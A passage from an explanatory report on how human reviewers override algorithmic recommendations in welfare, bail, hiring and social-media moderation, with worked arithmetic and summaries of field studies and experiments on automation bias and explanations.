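They didn't ignore it completely, though. Before the tool was introduced, they investigated 58% of the calls that warranted the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. Their overall investigation rate stayed near 45% over the same period, so a manager who tracked only that rate would have missed the change.

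De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff were better able to catch the tool's mistakes because they could still see the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff who started later might have caught fewer.

### Review time, second opinions and breakdowns

Review time is most useful for showing that a caseworker didn't read a file. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a caseworker who keeps one open for ten minutes may have been doing something else. Comparing times between files is more informative than looking at the average. A caseworker who spends nine seconds on both a two-page renewal and a 40-page new application probably isn't reading the application.

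In a blind second review, another person decides the file without seeing the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. This can reveal real errors, including kinds nobody thought to plant. But if the second reviewer is wrong on 5% of files and the system on 1%, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 59 files in 1,000, and the system will be right on roughly 50 of those. A third person therefore has to settle the disagreements before anyone counts them as the system's errors. The review may still miss an error if, for example, a forged lease deceives all three.

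Splitting an override rate by group shows where to investigate. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. The override rate stayed between 34% and 40% every year from 2020 to 2024, which suggests a stable process. But it varied by specialty, from 4% in emergency care (3 of 75 alerts) to 57% in rheumatology (64 of 112).

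The gap was even larger between patients who had been prescribed such a drug before and those who had not. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts when an earlier prescription was on record, but only about 4% when there was none. They may have had good reason to think that a patient who had tolerated the drug would tolerate it again, or they may have renewed old prescriptions without thinking. The breakdown identifies the patients whose records someone should read, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

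Comparing override rates between organisations is riskier. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026) compared hospitals whose pumps warn staff when a programmed dose falls outside set limits. Hospitals that used these limits about equally often still had very different override rates, and the study suggests that they had configured their pumps differently. A ranking of hospitals by override rate would therefore partly reflect pump settings, not just how nurses respond to alerts.

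Small samples also produce differences by chance. A caseworker whose true override rate is 5% will record anything from about 3% to 7% on a normal day with 400 files. Over a month of 8,000 files, the range narrows to about 4.5% to 5.5%, so a monthly rate of 8% would be a real change. Her own behaviour might not be the cause, since the supplier might have updated the system or the office might have given her harder files.

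### When the decision hides the outcome

Measuring the accuracy of overrides requires knowing the right answer for each one, and in some jobs the decision itself prevents anyone from learning it. If a bail judge releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice, she will find out whether the defendant returns to court. If she detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody will know whether he would have returned.

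In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023; journal version 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found a way around this using 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations overall, 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. Because the algorithm recommended release in most cases, more than half of the overrides were still detentions, whose outcomes could not be observed.

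Guesses about how detained defendants would have behaved if released can't establish how many judges did worse than the algorithm. The share is 98% if every detained defendant would have behaved well, and zero if every one would have missed court or been arrested again.

The researchers instead used the fact that the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone whose risk score was below a certain level, and their results show roughly what would happen if the court released everyone below that score. Where no judge had released everyone, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

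They repeated this at different scores to estimate how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Matching the rates matters because a judge may override the algorithm just to release more people, without disagreeing about who is risky.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been with the algorithm. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked.

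The estimate of 69% has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the comparison with random choice is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. Both comparisons depend on the extended trend being right, though the researchers obtained similar results when they extended it in other ways. Because judges might have cared more about serious crimes than about missed court dates, the researchers also weighted misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

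The study also suggests that individual reviewers are hard to rate. The judges averaged about 610 cases each, yet Angelova and colleagues say most of their estimates for single judges are too imprecise to be reliable. A caseworker with 20 overrides a month would be much harder to assess.

### Do people who override more override worse?

If frequent overriders were always worse at overriding, the override rate would at least help to identify weak reviewers. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found such a pattern in a study of 15 firms that had introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst, but managers could still hire whom they wanted.

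The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. In an earlier version of the study, from 2017, Hoffman and colleagues report that the 445 managers made, on average, 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for 6–7% less time. Length of stay mattered because the firms paid for several weeks of training and half of all workers left within 99 days.

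Data on output per hour from six of the firms showed no sign that managers had accepted shorter stays in return for better workers. The individual exceptions also looked poor. Among applicants whom a manager first passed over for a red one and hired later, greens stayed 14% longer than the red hires and yellows 12% longer. Greens first passed over for a yellow applicant stayed only 4% longer than the yellow hires, a difference that could have been due to chance.

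The researchers could see who was hired but not who received an offer, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where a green applicant turned the job down. The result held when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where a declined offer was less likely to explain an exception.

In the bail study, however, judges who overrode the algorithm more often were not significantly better or worse than the others, and the best and worst judges overrode it at similar rates. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. For example, after a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

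The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A modest relationship could have gone unnoticed among only 62 judges. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from bad exceptions. Either way, an office can't assume that its most frequent overriders are its worst reviewers. In Allegheny County, staff would have followed more wrong labels if their manager had made them override less.

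### When the rate becomes a target

Suppose an office worries about blanket approval and tells caseworkers to override at least 10% of recommendations. The caseworker who makes 49 overrides on strong suspicion now needs 51 more. If she picks them at random from the files she would have accepted, about 48 of the 51 will be mistakes. Her manager would see that she had met the target, but her total would fall from 931 right decisions to about 886, fewer than the 900 she would get by accepting every recommendation.

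She could do less damage by overriding on weaker suspicion, which would bring her override rate close to 10% and still leave 924 files decided correctly. But that requires reading the files carefully, which takes longer than picking some at random. She might also change trivial details that are logged as overrides, such as the wording of a letter.

A cap causes the opposite problem. If the office allows only 20 overrides per 1,000 files, she can't get more than 920 right, even if every override is correct. This is still better than accepting everything, so a cap is less dangerous than a quota when the system is good. Hoffman and colleagues mention theoretical work showing that a firm may sometimes do best to cap managers' exceptions. They also warn that limits could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of those who have good reasons to depart from the test.

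An office can discourage overrides without setting a limit, by making people answer for them. Judges who face re-election, for example, could lose votes if they release a dangerous defendant against an algorithm's advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, such judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. Scrutiny therefore lowered the override rate, but misconduct rates changed little.

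A recommendation can also protect a decision-maker from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared judges' bail decisions with and without algorithmic recommendations. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. The judges had learned nothing new about the defendant's predicted risk, but they could now point to a recommendation if the decision went wrong. Albright's results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

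Staff who have to justify overrides don't always defer to the system. Hotline staff in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval and still overrode a third of the mandatory labels. The county's investigators could handle only a limited number of cases, which may have made supervisors willing to approve. If a supervisor treated every request as a complaint about the system, staff would soon stop asking for overrides.

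### Is there a healthy range?

None of these field studies supports a fixed range, such as 5% to 15%, outside which an office should investigate a reviewer. In the hiring data, workers' stays became shorter as exceptions increased, with no sign of a safe middle range. The bail study found no clear relationship. The Harvard prescribers overrode most alerts, and about two thirds of the sampled overrides by the heaviest overriders were appropriate. Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on how to measure good reliance even in experiments, where researchers know the right answers. They excluded studies that measured only how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer.

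The arithmetic is also a reason not to set a universal range for override rates. In the earlier examples, the caseworker's best override rate was 4.9% with the 90%-accurate system, close to zero with the 99%-accurate one, and as high as 21.5% when missed errors were much worse than false overrides. A rule that flags rates outside 5% to 15% would wrongly flag her in all three situations.

An office that has measured the system's error rate can at least use twice that rate as an upper limit on overrides, provided the decisions are yes/no and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. There is no matching lower limit, because a reviewer who can't tell the system's errors from its correct decisions should override nothing. The office would have to use seeded cases to find out whether she can.

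The override rate is more useful as a reason to investigate when something else has changed. If a new rule on housing support makes a tenth of the system's recommendations wrong from 1 April, the override rate should rise in April. If it is still 4.9% at the end of the month, the office should read some of the accepted files.

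## Why do content reviewers both miss harmful posts and remove lawful ones?

Social media platforms use AI classifiers to flag posts that may be harmful, and human reviewers to decide on many of them. A reviewer can accept a classifier's mistake, just as a caseworker can accept a faulty recommendation. She may also prefer removal whatever the classifier's verdict, because leaving a harmful post up can get her employer into more trouble than removing a harmless one. Both tendencies lead to removal when the classifier wrongly flags a lawful post. Many harmful posts stay up because the classifier never flags them and no reviewer sees them.

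### From classifier to appeal

A classifier scores each new post on how likely it is to break the law or the platform's rules. A platform might remove the highest-scoring posts automatically, send those with intermediate scores to reviewers and leave the rest online. Reviewers also handle posts that users report.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act of 2022 (DSA) lets users challenge a platform's moderation decisions. The platform must explain a removal to the user who posted the content, who can complain to the platform. A user who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Anyone still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform, or to court.

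According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions rather than the law directly. A lawful insult, for example, can break those terms, so a removal is wrongful only if the post broke neither the law nor the terms.

### Trusting the classifier or playing safe

A complacent reviewer tends to accept the classifier's verdict, whether to remove a post or keep it, while a risk-averse reviewer tends to remove posts whatever the verdict.

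| Classifier's verdict | The post | Complacency favours | Risk aversion favours | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Violation | Removal | Removal | They add up, and the removal is correct |
| Flagged | No violation | Removal | Removal | They add up, and the removal is wrongful |
| Not flagged | Violation | Leaving it up | Removal | They offset, and risk aversion may catch the violation |
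| Not flagged | No violation | Leaving it up | Removal | They offset, and complacency may save the post |

When reviewers see only flagged posts, complacent and risk-averse reviewers both remove nearly everything, so a platform can't tell them apart by their decisions. It could distinguish them by adding some unflagged posts to the queue. A complacent reviewer would leave nearly all of those up, including the violations, while a risk-averse reviewer would remove many that broke no rule.

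Complacency and risk aversion need different remedies. More time per post might help a complacent reviewer, but a risk-averse one can read every post carefully and still remove any she is unsure about.

### How sure should a reviewer be?

Removing posts on a mere suspicion can be sensible if missed violations do enough harm. Suppose a wrongful removal costs *w*, a missed violation costs *m*, and the probability that a post is a violation is *p*. If the reviewer removes the post, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*w*. If she leaves it up, the expected cost is *pm*. Removal is better when *pm* is larger than (1 − *p*)*w*, which means that:

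*p* > *w*/(*w* + *m*)

If both mistakes are equally bad, she should remove posts that are more than 50% likely to be violations. If a missed violation is nine times as bad (*m* = 9*w*), the threshold falls to 10%.

For example, a platform might have five groups of 100 posts, in which the probability of a violation is 5%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 95%. The 500 posts then include 230 violations and 270 posts that break no rule. The platform's classifier flags everything above 30%.

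| Rule | Wrongly removed | Violations missed | Cost if *m* = *w* | Cost if *m* = 9*w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove above 50% | 35 | 65 | 100 | 620 |
| Approve every flag (above 30%) | 95 | 25 | 120 | 320 |
| Remove above 10% | 175 | 5 | 180 | 220 |
| Remove everything | 270 | 0 | 270 | 270 |

(The costs are in multiples of *w*.)

A reviewer who approves every flag in effect adopts the threshold that the classifier's engineers chose, which may suit neither way of weighing missed violations against wrongful removals. A risk-averse reviewer with a 10% threshold would wrongly remove 175 posts if she saw all 500. If she sees only the 300 flagged posts, she removes them all, just as a complacent colleague would, which results in 95 wrongful removals and 25 missed violations. Neither reviewer can catch those 25 because they are in the two groups that the classifier didn't flag.

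Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Reviewers reduce the total by learning more about a post than its score shows, for instance by reading the conversation around it. A reviewer who could tell exactly which 40 posts in the middle group were violations would wrongly remove 35 posts in all and miss 25 violations, matching the lower figure for each mistake under the 50% and 30% rules.

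### What a mistake costs the reviewer

The consequences that guide a reviewer's decisions may be very different from the harm a mistake does to users. Liability is one reason. Under EU law, a platform is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it can become liable if it learns of the content and fails to act quickly. A user's report can give it that knowledge. Leaving up a reported post therefore carries a legal risk that removing it usually does not.

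Some laws also set deadlines. The EU's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, gives platforms one hour to remove content after an order from a national authority. The authority has already judged the post, so the platform's reviewer has little left to decide. The reviewer has more to decide under the US Take It Down Act of 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the person shown reports that someone published it without consent. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a platform that ignores a valid request, but the Act shields a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith. Considering this law alone, *w* is close to zero for the platform, and so is the removal threshold.

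Deadlines also limit how much a reviewer can find out. With a day to investigate each of the 100 posts in the middle group, she might establish which 40 are violations. If she has to decide at once and her threshold is 10%, she removes all 100, and 60 of those removals are wrongful.

A platform's own quality scores can have a similar effect. Suppose auditors recheck a sample of a reviewer's decisions and deduct five points for a missed violation but one for a wrongful removal. She protects her score by removing any post with more than a one-in-six chance of being a violation. If the auditors treat the classifier's verdict as the right answer, she scores best by always agreeing with the classifier.

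Speed targets encourage complacency, but they push reviewers towards removal only if removing a post takes less work than keeping it. The effect of distress is harder to predict. Reviewers who see abuse and violence all day might start to regard every doubtful post as dangerous, or they might stop reacting to posts that would shock anyone else. They might also spend less time looking at each post.

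Wrongful removals mostly harm the users who lose their posts, but they may also harm people who never saw those posts. EFF, a digital rights group, cites a warning from Human Rights Watch that removals of extremist content may be destroying evidence of serious crimes. A reviewer who removes a video of an air strike will probably never learn that a prosecutor needed it.

Platforms also have reasons to remove less. Reviewers cost money, and divisive posts often attract the engagement that platforms sell to advertisers. Wrongful removals annoy users and politicians. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal content and the most serious violations, and would generally wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. It also said it would require much more confidence before removing a post. Its chief executive, Mark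 Zuckerberg, acknowledged that Meta would catch fewer harmful posts as a result. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 30% to 50% prevents 60 wrongful removals and lets 40 more violations through.

### Experiments with AI verdicts

The general causes of automation bias apply to moderation too, but there is less evidence on how AI verdicts affect decisions about posts. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 members of the public report illegal posts in a mock social media feed. Each participant saw ten harmless posts and two that were illegal under German law, and had to choose which legal provision each illegal post broke. One group had no help, a second had an AI assistant that recommended one provision and gave a reason, and a third saw AI-written arguments for and against several provisions.

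| | Right provision when the AI was right | Right provision when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

Participants who saw arguments on both sides were much less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, even though it supported the wrong provision more strongly than the right one. When the AI was right, the difference of 4.7 points could be due to chance. Wrong suggestions that were close to the right answer, such as citing the law on incitement to crime when the post was hate speech, misled people more than irrelevant ones did.

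After the AI suggested too broad a provision, participants chose a severe action such as removal in 81.5% of cases with a single recommendation and 91.7% with arguments on both sides, a difference that could be due to chance. The posts were illegal, so removing them may have been right, although Sekwenz and colleagues treat these choices as over-removal. The researchers also excluded participants for reporting harmless posts, the mistake that most resembles a wrongful removal. Their results show that people follow wrong advice about *why* a post is illegal, but not whether they would follow wrong advice to remove a lawful one.

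*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studied real moderation on Wikipedia, where a tool flags an edit when a machine-learning system's score for likely damage passes a set level. Edits just above and just below that level are almost equally likely to be damaging, so any sharp difference in how moderators treat them should come from the flag. Across 23 language editions, moderators reverted flagged edits more often. The effect was greatest for established editors, whose edits moderators otherwise tend to scrutinise less than newcomers'.

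Other Wikipedia users were also less likely to undo these reverts, which suggests that the flags drew attention to edits that deserved reverting. But these users may have deferred to the same flags, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the reverts were right.

AI suggestions can also weaken biases people already have. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge disputes between customers and merchants on a Chinese review platform. People judging alone favoured the more powerful party in several ways, and suggestions labelled as AI reduced most of these biases but amplified a few. The researchers prepared good suggestions from real moderators' judgements, so the study didn't test the effect of faulty ones.

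### Hateful posts that stay up

The largest study of missed violations examined Twitter before Elon Musk bought it in late 2022. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) collected every public tweet from one day in September 2022, and three trained people labelled each of 540,000 sampled tweets. Five months later, about 80% of the tweets that broke Twitter's rules on hate speech were still online. The other 20% overstates Twitter's enforcement, because some users delete their own tweets. Only 8.6% had disappeared because Twitter suspended the user.

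With other characteristics held constant, tweets containing scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. For hate speech, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear if they were violent or had attracted more engagement. Reviewers who removed posts whenever they were in doubt would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but the data don't show whether reviewers saw the remaining hateful tweets and kept them or never saw them.

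Tonneau and colleagues then tested whether current classifiers could do better. No threshold caught most of the hate without also catching many harmless tweets. Many of the false alarms were rude tweets that did not attack a protected group, or tweets that quoted hate speech to discuss it. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) cites work showing that classifiers misjudge African-American English, and *HateBuffer* (2025) notes that they can flag posts that argue against hate because they use words similar to those in hateful posts. A reviewer who follows the classifier will therefore remove more lawful posts from some groups than from others.

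The classifiers were more useful for ranking. On average, half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. But only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, so a reviewer who worked through those high-scoring tweets would see about one hateful tweet in every 22, and people tend to overlook things that rarely appear.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated reviewers working down a list of tweets ranked by hatefulness and early engagement. Twitter's reported staff could have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English tweets and about $21 million a year for German tweets. They conclude that hate persists because platforms choose not to pay for more review, rather than because the technology falls short. The simulation is good evidence that more reviewers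 would reduce exposure to hate. But the cost estimates cover only reviewers' time, not the harm from lawful tweets they would wrongly remove, and even the trained labellers agreed only moderately on borderline tweets.

### What the EU database records

The DSA requires platforms to send the European Commission a statement of reasons for each restriction they impose, and the Commission publishes these in a database. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million statements that eight large platforms submitted over four months, or about 3.6 million a day. Platforms made the vast majority of these decisions automatically. Automated decisions were also faster, perhaps partly because platforms automate the easy cases.

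People still make most moderation decisions for some kinds of content. *HateBuffer* reports that X (formerly Twitter) handled only 0.25% of posts flagged for hate speech automatically in 2024. Self-reported figures should be treated with caution, though, because Papaevangelou and Votta cite research showing that X described its moderation as entirely manual in the database but acknowledged using automated tools in its own transparency reports.

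The database is a poor source on reviewers' errors. It records only the restrictions that platforms imposed, so it omits violations that everyone missed. Platforms don't have to state the language of a post, so it is hard to tell whether moderation is worse in smaller languages. A statement marked as manual also doesn't show whether the reviewer examined the post or just approved a flag.

### What appeals can and cannot show

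Users who appeal often win. According to the European Commission, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through internal complaints in the DSA's first two years. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, the blogger Maynard compiled the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. A few companies dominate that total, and all the figures are self-reported.

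These percentages are not error rates, because users choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose two platforms each remove 10,000 posts and decide every appeal correctly.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 500 (5%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 120 | 120 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 280 | 280 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 30% | 30% |

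On platform A, users appeal 24% of wrongful removals but only about 3% of correct ones, because most users know when they have broken a rule. On platform B, users appeal 4% of both. The platforms have identical appeal records, but B makes six times as many wrongful removals. Only independent checks of a random sample of removals would reveal this difference. Each platform would also need to check a sample of the posts it left up, since appeals reveal a missed violation only if somebody reported the post and then complained.

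Reversal rates at outside dispute bodies are even harder to interpret. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, had ruled on about 1,500 disputes by autumn 2025 and decided more than three quarters against the platform (Jahangir, 2025, *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute Settlements?*). Many of these were default decisions, which the centre makes in the user's favour if the platform hasn't supplied the post after 30 days. In these cases the platform did not cooperate or could not find the post, and nobody judged whether its original decision was right.

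Appeals Centre Europe acknowledges in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that defaults remained common afterwards. Courthouse News reports that the centre received more than 24,000 complaints from April 2025 to March 2026 and repeatedly found that platforms had left hateful posts up and deleted legitimate ones. These cases confirm that both mistakes happen on the same platforms, but they don't show how common either is.

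### Two Oversight Board cases

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, publishes detailed accounts of individual cases. The Board selects cases for their importance, so they are no better than appeals for estimating error rates, but the accounts can show where in the process a mistake arose.

In 2022 the Board ruled on a cartoon of police violence in Colombia. Meta had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of images that its systems remove automatically, so one mistake led to removals wherever people had posted it. Reviewers reversed the removals for 98% of the 215 users who appealed, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank, and its systems kept removing it until the case reached the Board.

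The Board's 2024 decision on a speech in Pakistan's parliament shows how uncertain the right answer can be. During a political crisis, a politician had called for the "hanging" of public officials, including himself. Meta's systems flagged a news video of the speech 45 times as possible incitement to violence. One reviewer found a violation and another did not. Meta's policy experts decided to leave the video up, and the Board agreed. Similar systems that react to the same words can repeat the same mistake, so the 45 flags may have been weaker evidence than a reviewer might have assumed.

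Appeals let users supply context that a classifier and a hurried reviewer lack. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* recommends telling users whether a person or a machine removed their post, and letting them explain, for example, that the post was satire.

### Does legal pressure cause over-removal?

Critics of moderation laws argue that large fines for leaving up illegal content push platforms to remove lawful posts as well. The threshold formula supports this reasoning, since raising *m* for the platform without raising *w* lowers its threshold. Szczepanski (2026) argues in *DSA* that the Commission's own figures show the Act made automatic moderation stricter. But stricter moderation need not mean more wrongful removals, and platforms may have changed their classifiers or rules for other reasons.

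The Commission rejects the criticism. In a written answer to the European Parliament, its executive vice-president Virkkunen (2026) pointed out that the DSA does not define which content is illegal, and that appeals under it have restored millions of posts. The DSA does give platforms a reason to avoid wrongful removals. They have to deal with complaints about them, and RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) explains that failures in their appeal systems can bring fines of up to 6% of global revenue. But the restored posts don't settle the dispute, because a platform had first restricted each of them by mistake. Nobody can say whether the DSA has reduced or increased such mistakes without knowing how many there would have been under a different law.

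The law may prompt some removals that count as enforcement of a platform's own terms, because a platform can respond to legal pressure by widening its terms to cover anything that might be illegal. The Commission's position therefore has less support than it seems to from the fact that 99% of decisions enforce platforms' own terms and few removals rest directly on the law.

The Twitter study is some evidence against a strong effect of legal pressure. In 2022, platforms faced fines of up to €50 million under Germany's Network Enforcement Act if they systematically failed to remove illegal content, but Tonneau and colleagues found no link between a hateful tweet's language and its chance of removal. If the law had made Twitter much more cautious, Twitter should have removed hateful tweets in German more often. However, the legal duty to remove posts depended on complaints about illegal content,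 and many tweets that broke Twitter's rules may have been legal or drawn no complaint. The finding also covers only hateful tweets, so it can't rule out wrongful removals of other posts.

Better evidence would come from having independent reviewers judge random samples of posts from before and after a law came into force, in countries where it applies and countries where it doesn't. Comparing EU countries would reveal little, because 99% of the platform decisions that Papaevangelou and Votta studied applied across the whole EU. There is good reason to think that one-sided penalties encourage removal, but there is no reliable estimate yet of how many lawful posts they affect.

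### Must a person read every complaint?

Article 20 of the DSA requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary way, and to reverse decisions that prove unjustified. Its sixth paragraph, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires suitably qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making them "solely on the basis of automated means".

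The legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that the requirement does not oblige a person to look at every complaint, because "supervision" can mean overseeing the process as a whole. A recital, part of the law's explanatory introduction, also says that complaint-handling *systems* should be subject to human review, but does not say the same of individual complaints.

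Their reading is possible, but the article's wording supports it less than the recital's does. The decisions that must not be "solely" automated are the reasoned decisions a platform sends to individual complainants. If software alone decided a complaint while an expert monitored general error rates, the complainant could fairly say that the decision in their case was solely automated.

Griffin and Stallman also argue that reviewing every complaint would require an impractically large workforce, and that overworked moderators with strict quotas would end up rubber-stamping automated decisions. But the headcount alone does not rule it out. On Maynard's figures, the largest platforms decided about 246,000 complaints a day in late 2025. At four minutes each, that is work for roughly 2,900 full-time reviewers across all of these platforms, and Griffin and Stallman say that Facebook alone has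 15,000 moderators. However, more users might complain if they expected a person to read their complaint, and the work requires people who know many languages.

Their concern about the quality of review is more persuasive. The Cigna case suggests that a reviewer who spends five seconds on each complaint adds little. They would rather have a smaller group of well-trained and better-paid experts check representative samples of decisions, find out what causes the classifier's errors and fix those causes. In the Colombian case, such experts could have removed the cartoon from the bank after the first few successful appeals, so that other users didn't have to appeal.

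But sampling doesn't help a user whose wrongly removed post is not in the sample. Griffin and Stallman accept this for minor decisions, such as hiding a comment, but not for the most serious ones. They say someone about to lose an account should generally be able to appeal to a person and discuss the case, with exceptions for spam and duplicate accounts.

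## Which measures improve reviewers' judgement of when to override?

Many measures meant to improve human review change only how readily reviewers override the system, so the catch rate *c* and the false-override rate *f* rise or fall together. A measure improves judgement only if it helps reviewers tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The more promising measures make a recommendation easier to check or show reviewers where the system is weak, as calibrated confidence scores do. Most of the evidence comes from short online experiments, so it is a rough guide to how reviewers would behave in an office.

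### Explanations and the effort of checking

Early tests of whether explanations help reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes were disappointing. Researchers had long hoped that reviewers who saw bad reasoning would reject the conclusion. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations with a plain confidence score on the law school questions mentioned earlier and on two easier tasks, judging whether a beer review or a book review was positive. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so each had a chance to correct the other.

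On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. Those who also saw the words behind the AI's answer highlighted were right 88% of the time. Explanations brought no significant gain on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, they tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious, and that people may have learned from them to rely on the AI less.

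In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggested that such failures occur because people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and the explanations in earlier experiments had not made checking easier. To test this, the researchers asked 340 people to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw its route highlighted. Wrong routes always went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could find the mistake.

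The highlighted route reduced acceptance of wrong answers only in the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve from scratch. Accuracy also rose in those mazes, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. People who instead received the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", accepted wrong answers more often than people who saw the highlighted line, and about as often as people who saw no explanation.

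These explanations were unusually helpful because every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong. A real system may give a plausible reason for a mistake, but an office can still make the system's reasons easier to check. If a system recommends refusing a family because "income exceeds the limit", the caseworker has to search the file to check. If it also quotes the monthly income and links to the payslip, she can compare the two figures in seconds. The court assistant described earlier quoted passages in this way, although the study did not test whether the quotations were what helped the students.

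Explanations can also affect the same person in opposite ways. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help. Explanations were directly linked to fewer switches from a right answer to a wrong one. But they also made people see the AI as more competent and more responsible for the decision, and people who saw it that way gave up more right answers. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not these attitudes, so it is less certain that the attitudes caused people to give up right answers.

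In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations are often not enough to reduce automation bias or make decisions more accurate. They recommend explanations that get people to verify the answer independently.

### More right decisions without better judgement

The used-car experiment shows how a measure can raise accuracy even if nobody gets better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers, and the AI's advice was correct for 75% of the cars. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. A second group also saw its separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, a third saw the verdict with a plain-language explanation, and a fourth saw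 the verdict and the separate assessments with explanations.

| What participants saw | Right advice accepted (1 − *f*) | Wrong advice overridden (*c*) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Verdict and component assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Verdict and explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Verdict, component assessments and explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

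Between the top row and the bottom row, acceptance of right advice rose by 9.6 percentage points and the catch rate fell by 8.4. Nearly equal changes like these would occur if people had agreed with the AI more often whether or not it was right. The gap between *c* and *f* grew only slightly, from 11.6 points to 12.8.

Accuracy rose anyway because most of the advice was right. The paper plots the four groups on a chart with acceptance of right advice on one axis and the catch rate on the other. Contour lines on the chart join points of equal accuracy, much as contours on a map join points of equal height. For a 75%-accurate system:

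accuracy = 0.75 × (1 − *f*) + 0.25 × *c*

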